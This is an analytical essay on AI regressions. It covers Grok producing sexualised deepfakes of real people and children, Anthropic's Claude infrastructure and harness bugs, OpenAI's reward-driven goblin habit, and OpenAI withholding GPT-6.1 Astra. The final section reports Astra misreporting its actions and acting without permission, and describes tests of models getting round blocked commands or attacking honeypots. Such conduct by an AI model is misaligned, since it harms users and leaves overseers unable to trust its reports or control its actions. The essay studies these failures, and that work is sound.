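Grok's largest scandal followed the launch of a feature in December 2025, when xAI added its image-editing tools to X so that anyone with an account could alter a picture. Users began asking Grok to undress real people or put them in sexual poses. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

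Grok already had this ability. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes a person who worked on the image generator and had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring of 2025. That person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates technology for families, also dates the deepfakes to the summer of 2025.

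A loosened filter explains less of the scandal, although xAI had relaxed its rules beforehand. It had originally told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but it had dropped this precaution by that summer. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report that anyone removed a filter in December. X's existing filters were unsuited to the task because they caught child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known ones, and a newly edited picture wouldn't be in the database.

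So the December launch seems to have turned an existing fault into a widespread one. If Grok had already been complying with nine in ten requests for months, its compliance couldn't have risen much, and the surge must have come mostly from more people asking. Some of them asked because of the craze itself, which Musk appeared to encourage in posts on X. The estimates begin in the last week of December, so they don't show how much of the surge came from the craze and how much from the launch. Reverting to an older version of the model would probably not have made Grok safer, but removing the feature would have reduced the number of images.

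X first limited image generation to paying users, which critics saw as charging for abuse. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked the tool, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026, and California and the European Commission opened their own. Late on 14 January, xAI announced limits on image editing for all users (Reuters, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, 2026). X also said it would block images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. The Washington Post found that people in the United States could still make these images in the Grok app.

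The restrictions didn't end the problem elsewhere either. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In October 2026 Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, and narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

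Ofcom opened its investigation into X partly to determine whether the company had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. EU law also requires large platforms to assess their risks. None of the three annual reports X has published under that law assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse images on its platform a "low risk item". As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced a decision.

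## Claude: the same models with faults in the software around them

Anthropic has twice traced weeks of complaints about its Claude models to faults in the systems around them. The faults did not change the models' weights, so these cases can help show whether failures cluster around changes of any kind, but not whether they cluster around new weights. They were also failures of quality rather than safety. Claude wrote worse code, garbled some answers and lost track of its work, but Anthropic reported no dangerous behaviour in either case.

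### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Users began reporting worse or inconsistent answers in August 2025, and Anthropic published a postmortem the next month. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three separate bugs had overlapped.

One was a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for a different *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log on Anthropic's status page, describes what is evidently the same bug. It ran from 5 August to 4 September and affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but its impact grew only from 29 August, so for more than three weeks there was little for anyone to notice.

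Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused errors during text generation that corrupted the output. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the serving software picks each token from the most likely candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those candidates on TPUs, and the compiler sometimes translated it incorrectly. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. InfoQ calls it latent, so something must have triggered it in late August, presumably a change in the code that Anthropic was compiling. InfoQ doesn't report what share of traffic either TPU bug affected.

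Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform. Two people could send the same question and get answers of different quality because their requests went to different servers. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and they didn't point to any single cause. The engineers needed several attempts to work out the causes. On 9 September the status page listed two bugs, both fixed. Three days later Anthropic added another model to the list of affected models, and the final postmortem described three bugs.

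Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations at more points in its systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was surprised that the postmortem relied so heavily on evaluations and showed no real unit tests, which check one small piece of code exactly. Hearn had a point about the compiler bug, because a unit test can compare the approximate method's candidates with the correct ones, whereas an evaluation detects the error only if the error lowers the average score noticeably.

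### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings.

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Days live | Models affected |
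|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn, because of a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, had the same problems, but Anthropic's API, which outside developers use to send requests straight to the models, did not. Since the products and the API used the same weights, this is good evidence that the weights didn't cause the problems.

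The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent, so the company made medium the default and told users in a pop-up. The tests had therefore caught the loss in intelligence, and Anthropic's mistake was to accept it. After complaints, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. The company eventually restored high effort and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

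### How the caching bug made Claude forget its reasons

A model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code resends the whole conversation each time Claude has to act. This includes the user's messages, the results of commands and the reasoning Claude wrote before each step. That reasoning is Claude's record of why it made earlier edits.

Processing a long conversation from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic temporarily stores the work already done in a cache. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what is new. The cache expires after a period without activity, and a user who returns later is charged for processing the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session in which one message after an hour's break used up a significant part of the user's allowance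 (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*).

The 26 March change was meant to make that first message cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would remove the old reasoning once, since the cache was already gone, and then go back to sending the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for the clearing feature, describes this as a trade-off between continuity of reasoning and space.

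But once a session had been idle for an hour, the instruction to clear stayed on, so every later request in that session made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current task.

Suppose Claude is fixing a program that shows the wrong delivery dates. It finds that the dates are correct in the database but one file converts time zones incorrectly, so it edits that file. The user goes to lunch and comes back with a follow-up question. A few turns later, Claude can still see that it changed the file, but not why. It may investigate the database again, or decide that the edit looks odd and undo it. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition, as well as strange tool choices.

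The bug also increased the processing that the change was meant to reduce. Removing reasoning changed the earlier text of the conversation, so it no longer matched the cache and the model had to process old material again. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed it

The change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff, but each check had a gap in what it could detect.

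The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests rarely leave a session idle that long. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but some users regularly returned to such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open at the time of writing and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones.

Reviewers would have had trouble spotting the bug because it depended on how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

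Staff often used different builds from the public. An internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit was a prompt instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks before release and saw no regression. During the April investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

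A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model solves 60% of tasks and engineers run 500 tasks under each of two prompts, the standard error of the difference (its typical error from chance) is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points, the same size as the drop. Making the drop twice as large as the standard error would take about 2,100 runs of each version. Using the same tasks for both prompts helps, but a modest test suite can still show "no regression" when there is one.

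### Why three changes looked like one vague decline

Users ran into different faults at different times. Someone who kept the default effort and finished every job in one sitting would have had worse results in March until they recovered on 7 April, while someone who always chose high effort but left sessions open overnight would have noticed nothing until 26 March. Together, the complaints looked like what Anthropic later called "broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first it could hardly tell them from normal variation in user feedback.

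Each of the three changes also reduced how much Claude thought, remembered or wrote, so a complaint about careless work could have come from any of them. Only the details of a complaint help to show which change was responsible. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude was "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to the maximum (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The lower default effort can't explain that, but the caching bug might.

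The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from reading widely before editing to editing almost at once. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic gave. The dates fit less well, because the shift began in late February, before any of the three changes.

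Two more changes could explain the difference. Cherny told users that in early February Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic had also stopped showing users the full reasoning, and Cherny argued that Laurenzo had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Hidden reasoning could explain the apparent fall in thinking, but not easily why Claude read fewer files. The postmortem doesn't discuss adaptive thinking, so there may be causes beyond the three it lists.

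It is also unclear how much damage the caching bug did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% covers only the length limit, and the company gave no figure for the bug. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's early responses implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic's staff and evaluations had failed to reproduce the problem, which probably made the complaints easier to dismiss.

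Overlaps like these are likely because harnesses change often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that five popular coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then tested 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model throughout. Each release attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. The share solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant improvement over time.

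Some of that range is chance. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, enough to spread the results of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 percentage points. The changes in token use are clearer. One release used 52% more tokens per task than the previous day's version and solved no more bugs. All the code changes behind the regressions that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software ran properly but not how well the agent did its job. The researchers also note that users who see a decline usually blame the model.

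### What else changed on the day of Opus 4.7

Anthropic released the length limit on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7, because the new model tended to write too much. It had spent the previous few weeks adjusting Claude Code to suit the model. Anthropic announced several other changes that day:

- a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), which can turn the same text into up to 35% more tokens
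- a higher default effort level in Claude Code, called xhigh
- automatic blocking of requests that suggest dangerous cybersecurity uses
- wider access to auto mode, in which Claude Code can act without asking the user to approve each step.

A programmer who found Claude worse on 17 April could reasonably have blamed any of these, or the new weights. The higher effort level should have improved the work, while the length limit made it worse. Opus 4.7 also follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so even unchanged lines of the prompt could have a new effect. Anthropic warned that old prompts might now give unexpected results.

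An improvement in the model can also hide a fault introduced at the same time. Suppose that with the old prompt, Opus 4.6 solves 70% of a set of tasks and Opus 4.7 solves 75%. If the length limit in the new prompt lowers the score by 3 points, users who switch to the new model and prompt together see a rise from 70% to 72% and have little reason to suspect a fault.

Testing all four combinations of model and prompt separates the effects of the two. Anthropic did this for the length limit in its ablations. The score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so neither the new weights nor Opus 4.7's more literal interpretation of instructions can be the main explanation. Dates alone would have been misleading here, as with Grok 3 in February 2025.

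### Whether a similar fault could weaken a safety behaviour

Some of Claude's safety behaviour depends on the system prompt. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the instructions for Anthropic's general chatbot before and after the April release. The new version has a much longer section on child safety, including an instruction to be extremely cautious for the rest of a conversation after refusing a request on those grounds. It also includes an instruction not to give specific diet or exercise figures to someone who shows signs of disordered eating. Another new passage calls for shorter answers and brief warnings. An edit to that passage could easily lead Claude to omit a warning that someone needed.

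Both safety rules also rely on Claude seeing what happened earlier in the conversation. The caching bug removed only Claude's reasoning, not the messages, so Claude would still have seen any earlier refusal. It might have lost a suspicion that appeared only in its reasoning. A bug that dropped messages would do more damage.

Auto mode similarly depends on the harness. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar explained that a second model checks each action against the conversation. This checker should stop Claude from publishing code if the user has said not to, but it would have no basis for doing so if a fault in the harness removed the user's message before the check.

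There are reasons to expect safety to hold up better than quality did. Training puts much of a model's safety behaviour into the weights, which a harness fault doesn't alter. Anthropic also uses separate safeguards, so one bug may not disable them all. The team says it has thousands of evaluations for auto mode and has paid outsiders to attack the system. That is much more testing than the length limit got, but these tests can find this kind of fault only if they run on the same build that users have.

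Safety failures would probably be harder to detect, though. Programmers complained about Claude Code because bad code wasted their time. Someone who gets a harmful answer that Claude should have refused may be pleased with it, and a missing warning is hard to notice. The Claude Code postmortem covers only quality and includes no safety tests of the affected versions, so it can't rule out a small effect on safety.

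Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 show that a software change can cause a serious failure by altering a model's instructions. The Claude cases show that such a change can also pass a careful company's checks and stay live for two weeks. Behaviour relevant to safety can also shift without any announced change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI could have put new weights behind that name, so the cause might be a new model version rather than the surrounding software.

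### Anthropic's remedies

After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic said that it would:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt
- keep running ablations to learn what each line of the prompt does
- use new tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and apply changes meant for one model only to that model
- add soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less intelligent
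- have more staff use exactly the same build as the public
- let its automated reviewer read related code.

The first two would probably have caught the length limit, since Anthropic eventually found it by running ablations on a broader set of evaluations. A gradual rollout could have exposed the caching bug even without a good measure of intelligence, because users with the new version would have had more cache misses than users with the old one. But Anthropic promised gradual rollouts only for changes that might trade off against intelligence, and its engineers thought the caching change was a way to save money and time. A stricter rule would cover every change to the model's input.

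Anthropic's September 2025 promises did not prevent the spring failures. About six months after it promised more sensitive evaluations, its evaluations at first failed to reproduce what users were reporting. The promises may have helped with the serving systems, because this time Anthropic could immediately rule those out.

One Reddit user reported that brevity instructions were still in Claude Code's prompt after the April reversal, according to InfoQ. The phrases the user quoted differ from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic could have removed those limits and left other requests for brevity in place.

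By July 2026 the system prompt had a designated owner who had to approve every change, and Claude Code used a different prompt for each model. The prompt for the newest models was 80% shorter, mainly because the team had found that examples and strict rules held those models back. The team had also found a few instructions that were right only about 90% of the time. Willison asked whether the team could now be sure that a prompt change was an improvement. "We don't have complete confidence," said Cat Wu, who works on the product. Wu said the team was writing new tests of Claude's behaviour by working through users' complaints, starting with the most important. Those tests should help with habits that annoy programmers, but they will do less for safety failures that nobody complains about.

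## A verbal habit that grew across successive OpenAI models

Each of the three faults in Claude Code began on a known day with a known change. OpenAI's models, by contrast, developed a habit of mentioning goblins over several versions. The main account is OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), which covers the models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. A goblin in a metaphor is harmless, but the same process could spread a harmful habit.

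### How OpenAI noticed

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for *verbal tics*. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurring expressions with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, presumably because both words were still rare. It concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

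GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in March 2026. Some users said the word was turning up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI investigated again, and this time it looked at the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. One of them, Nerdy, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

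(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

Part of the reason was Nerdy's system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the prompt alone wouldn't easily explain why the habit kept growing from one version to the next, so OpenAI also suspected the models' training.

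### How the habit spread from one personality to the others

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine how reward signals had scored the models' answers during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

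That percentage counts datasets, so it shows that the preference was widespread but not how strong it was. A weak preference could have been enough. If each round of training raised the odds of a goblin appearing by just 1%, 200 rounds would raise them about sevenfold (1.01^200 ≈ 7.3). Nobody at OpenAI had set out to reward goblins, but the signal was meant to reward playfulness, and goblins presumably made a metaphor look more playful.

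OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But the same weights produce the answers under every personality, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. To check for this, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared with and without the Nerdy prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers without the prompt.

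This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because some other part of the training could have raised both rates. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would be a better test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing that. The figures for released models also fit this explanation less well. Mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default, a much wider gap than in training, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Other personalities' prompts may have suppressed the habit, which would fit the fall under Efficient and Professional.

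Reusing the models' own answers as training examples then strengthened the habit. The reward had made goblins more common in those answers, so a model trained on them became still more likely to write about goblins. A habit can therefore reach a new model even if nobody applies the original reward again.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every answer mentioning an animal would have removed good answers too.

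### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. This was to be expected, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words.

These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees testing it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) posted the wording on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and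 unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction.

PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid. That's fair for GPT-5.5, because the habit was still in its weights. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, but they can help only models that OpenAI trains afterwards. The April post stops at GPT-5.5, so it has no evidence on whether those two fixes worked.

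### Why an alarm can miss gradual growth

OpenAI says the goblins "crept in subtly", unlike bugs that make a test score collapse and can be traced to one change. A check that compares each version only with the one before it can miss this kind of gradual growth.

Suppose a developer sets an alarm to sound whenever some behaviour is at least twice as common in a new version as in the version it replaces. The behaviour then becomes 60% more common at each of four transitions:

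| Version | Cases per 100,000 answers | Compared with the previous version | Compared with version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | – |
| B | 16 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| C | 25.6 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| D | 41 | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |
| E | 65.5 | 1.6 times | 6.6 times |

The alarm never sounds, even though the behaviour is now about 6.6 times as common as in version A. If each update had almost doubled the rate, the behaviour could have become almost 16 times as common without setting off the alarm.

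The actual increase in "goblin" was easier to detect. Its use rose 175% at GPT-5.1, to 2.75 times the earlier level, so this alarm would have gone off if OpenAI had been running it. It would not have gone off for "gremlin", or for "goblin" under the Default personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The people who looked at the figures in November saw a small quirk, and in absolute terms they were right. If they made a mistake, it was not addressing the cause while OpenAI continued to train new models.

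Averages can also hide a large rise among a small group of users. Imagine that every personality had started with the same rate of goblins and that only Nerdy changed, by the 39.8 times in PC Gamer's figures. At 2.5% of responses, it would multiply the overall rate by

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 39.8 ≈ 1.97

which is still just under the threshold. In reality other personalities changed too, so the overall rise was probably larger. But a developer who wants to catch this sort of thing has to check each personality or mode separately, including the unpopular ones.

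### Comparing with a fixed older version

Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, can catch slow drift. In the invented example, the same alarm would sound at version C, when the behaviour reaches 2.6 times its original rate. The comparison with the predecessor is still useful because it helps locate the transition where a problem began.

Comparing versions requires the developer to keep the old weights and run them again, using the same prompts and grader for old and new models. OpenAI warns in its report on the August 2026 update that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and test sets change. Counts from live traffic are less reliable because users change too. People probably asked ChatGPT about goblins more often after OpenAI's post, which could raise the count even if the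 model stayed the same.

The same report may contain a case of drift in a safety score. On a test that combines images with hateful requests, the failure rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 1.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol over four transitions, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its immediate predecessor. Failures are so rare that the rise could easily be noise. Still, a sevenfold rise is worth checking with a larger test, and comparing only the last two models would not reveal it.

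GPT-5.1 would have been a poor choice of older version for goblins because it already had the habit. Some changes are deliberate, and people will soon ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for a change the developer wanted. The developer can move the baseline forward, but each time it does, the behaviour can nearly double again without setting off the alarm.

A larger limitation is that someone has to be measuring the behaviour. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because one researcher happened to have come across a few. A developer could instead compare the frequency of every word in the old and new versions' answers. Wu and colleagues describe a study that used a similar method to find words that had become unexpectedly common in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. The study estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Such a comparison of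 ChatGPT's answers might well have turned up "goblin" even if nobody had suspected it. It would also turn up many harmless words, which a person would have to sort through.

Outsiders are in a worse position because they often can't get the old version or be sure which version they are using. For example, Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models and want researchers to keep collecting models' answers across updates.

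People outside AI companies can still detect some trends. Vals, a firm that evaluates AI models, compared 102 of them and found that those trained after July 2026 swear more than earlier ones, almost entirely in the reasoning they write before answering (TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026)). Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, suspects that harder training tasks are responsible but doesn't fully understand the cause. OpenAI could explain more about its models' goblin habit because it had the reward scores and the training data.

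### How a harmful habit would differ

Mentions of goblins were very easy to catch because they are easy to count, they look out of place in most answers, and people enjoy reporting them. A model that agreed with its users slightly more often in each version would be harder to notice, and a developer could not clean its training data by searching for a word.

Training a personality can change more than a model's vocabulary. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that Wu and colleagues summarise, five models trained to sound warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on tasks where mistakes matter. They also endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user seemed sad, while their scores on standard benchmarks held up. The experiment covered only models given the warmth training throughout, so it doesn't show whether the errors would spread to other personalities.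 The spread of the goblin habit suggests that they could. If so, a reward for being supportive in one optional mode might affect medical answers for people who never chose that mode.

Applying a weaker form of the reward that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic over five versions might eventually produce just as much flattery, without a weekend of users posting screenshots to mock it.

### Whether slow drift counts as clustering

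Mentions of goblins rose with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found the cause in training. This pattern supports the narrow claim that faults appear when a model's weights change. Each rise was a regression, even if some were small.

They are much weaker support for the idea that problems appear soon after an update and are easy to trace to it. OpenAI discovered the link to the Nerdy personality about four months after its first count. Both investigations followed launches, but people also examine new models more closely. If a harmful habit grew in the same way and was discovered late, a list of incidents would show one failure with no update near it, even though several updates had contributed.

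Drift also weakens the test of whether the previous version would have handled the same conversation better. In the invented example, going from version E back to version D removes little more than a third of the cases and leaves the behaviour at four times its original rate. An investigator who compared only those two versions could reasonably conclude that the latest update had made the behaviour somewhat more common, and miss that most of the increase came from earlier updates.

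## GPT-6.1 Astra: a regression found before release

OpenAI found the source of the goblin habit too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5, but in September 2026 it caught a more serious regression before release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal broke the story earlier that day after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

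OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, but dropped the plan one day before its annual developer conference, according to 鲍's *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had called it the most capable model it had ever deployed broadly. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused the week before.

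### What had become worse

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on *alignment*, how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, quotes the Journal's account of two regressions. The model didn't always tell users truthfully which actions it had and hadn't taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

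Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to clear out old files, and it also deletes a colleague's folder. The user can probably restore the folder from a backup if the agent reports the deletion, but if it reports only that it has finished, people may not notice until the backup is gone.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* put the decision in the context of industry leaders' warnings about ever more powerful AI. Pearl thought the model was just a faulty product and hadn't become a "super hacker". That fits the behaviour Jain described, but a faulty agent with access to someone's accounts can still do a lot of damage. Pearl mentioned one that deleted a Meta AI researcher's entire inbox without permission.

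Jain described the regressions in words. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its recent safety reports but has no entry for GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, pointed out the next day that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

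### The standard its predecessor had set

The detailed results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give some idea of what GPT-6.1 Astra had to match. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's failure rates from that card, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. The first three rows are for maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
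| Blocked command | Retrying the command or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a forbidden target that offers a shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | Unintended results, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tasks, with the policy | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

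The blocked-command test begins just after Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex, has refused a command. The tested model can stop, look for a safer way, retry nearly the same command, or exploit a badly configured checker. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. The warnings test is similar, but the barrier is part of the workplace software.

For the honeypot test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a copy of each answer in the surrounding test system. A model can get that copy by attacking the system, which nobody has asked it to do. GPT-6 Astra never tried to attack it, and solved the real problem 1.3% of the time.

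The workplace tasks involve tools such as email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task can be completed safely. The *confirmation policy* is a set of instructions specifying when the model must stop for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

OpenAI also tested honesty. One test used coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, such as by claiming checks they hadn't run. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, models needed web search but the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

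OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard and ran most of them without its usual safeguards, so the results are not estimates of how often the models misbehave in normal use. It also revised some of the tests on 22 September, so it may have tested GPT-6.1 Astra on different versions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, so the next version could only match it or do worse. Some apparent regressions after such a score will be luck. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22), and an equally good successor that fails twice would then look worse. Luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, though, because Jain described high levels of deception.

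A model could also regress from GPT-6 Astra and still be better than older models. If GPT-6.1 Astra had worked around 30% of warnings, for example, it would have been worse than GPT-6 Astra, at 19%, but much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 64%. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held back a model that was dangerous by any standard or one that was worse than an unusually good predecessor.

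### Staying in scope without becoming lazy

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect. It was less lazy, meaning it was less likely to give up at the first obstacle or do only part of the job. Jain told the Journal that safety involves a trade-off, and that OpenAI has to find the line "between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a model meets obstacles in a task.

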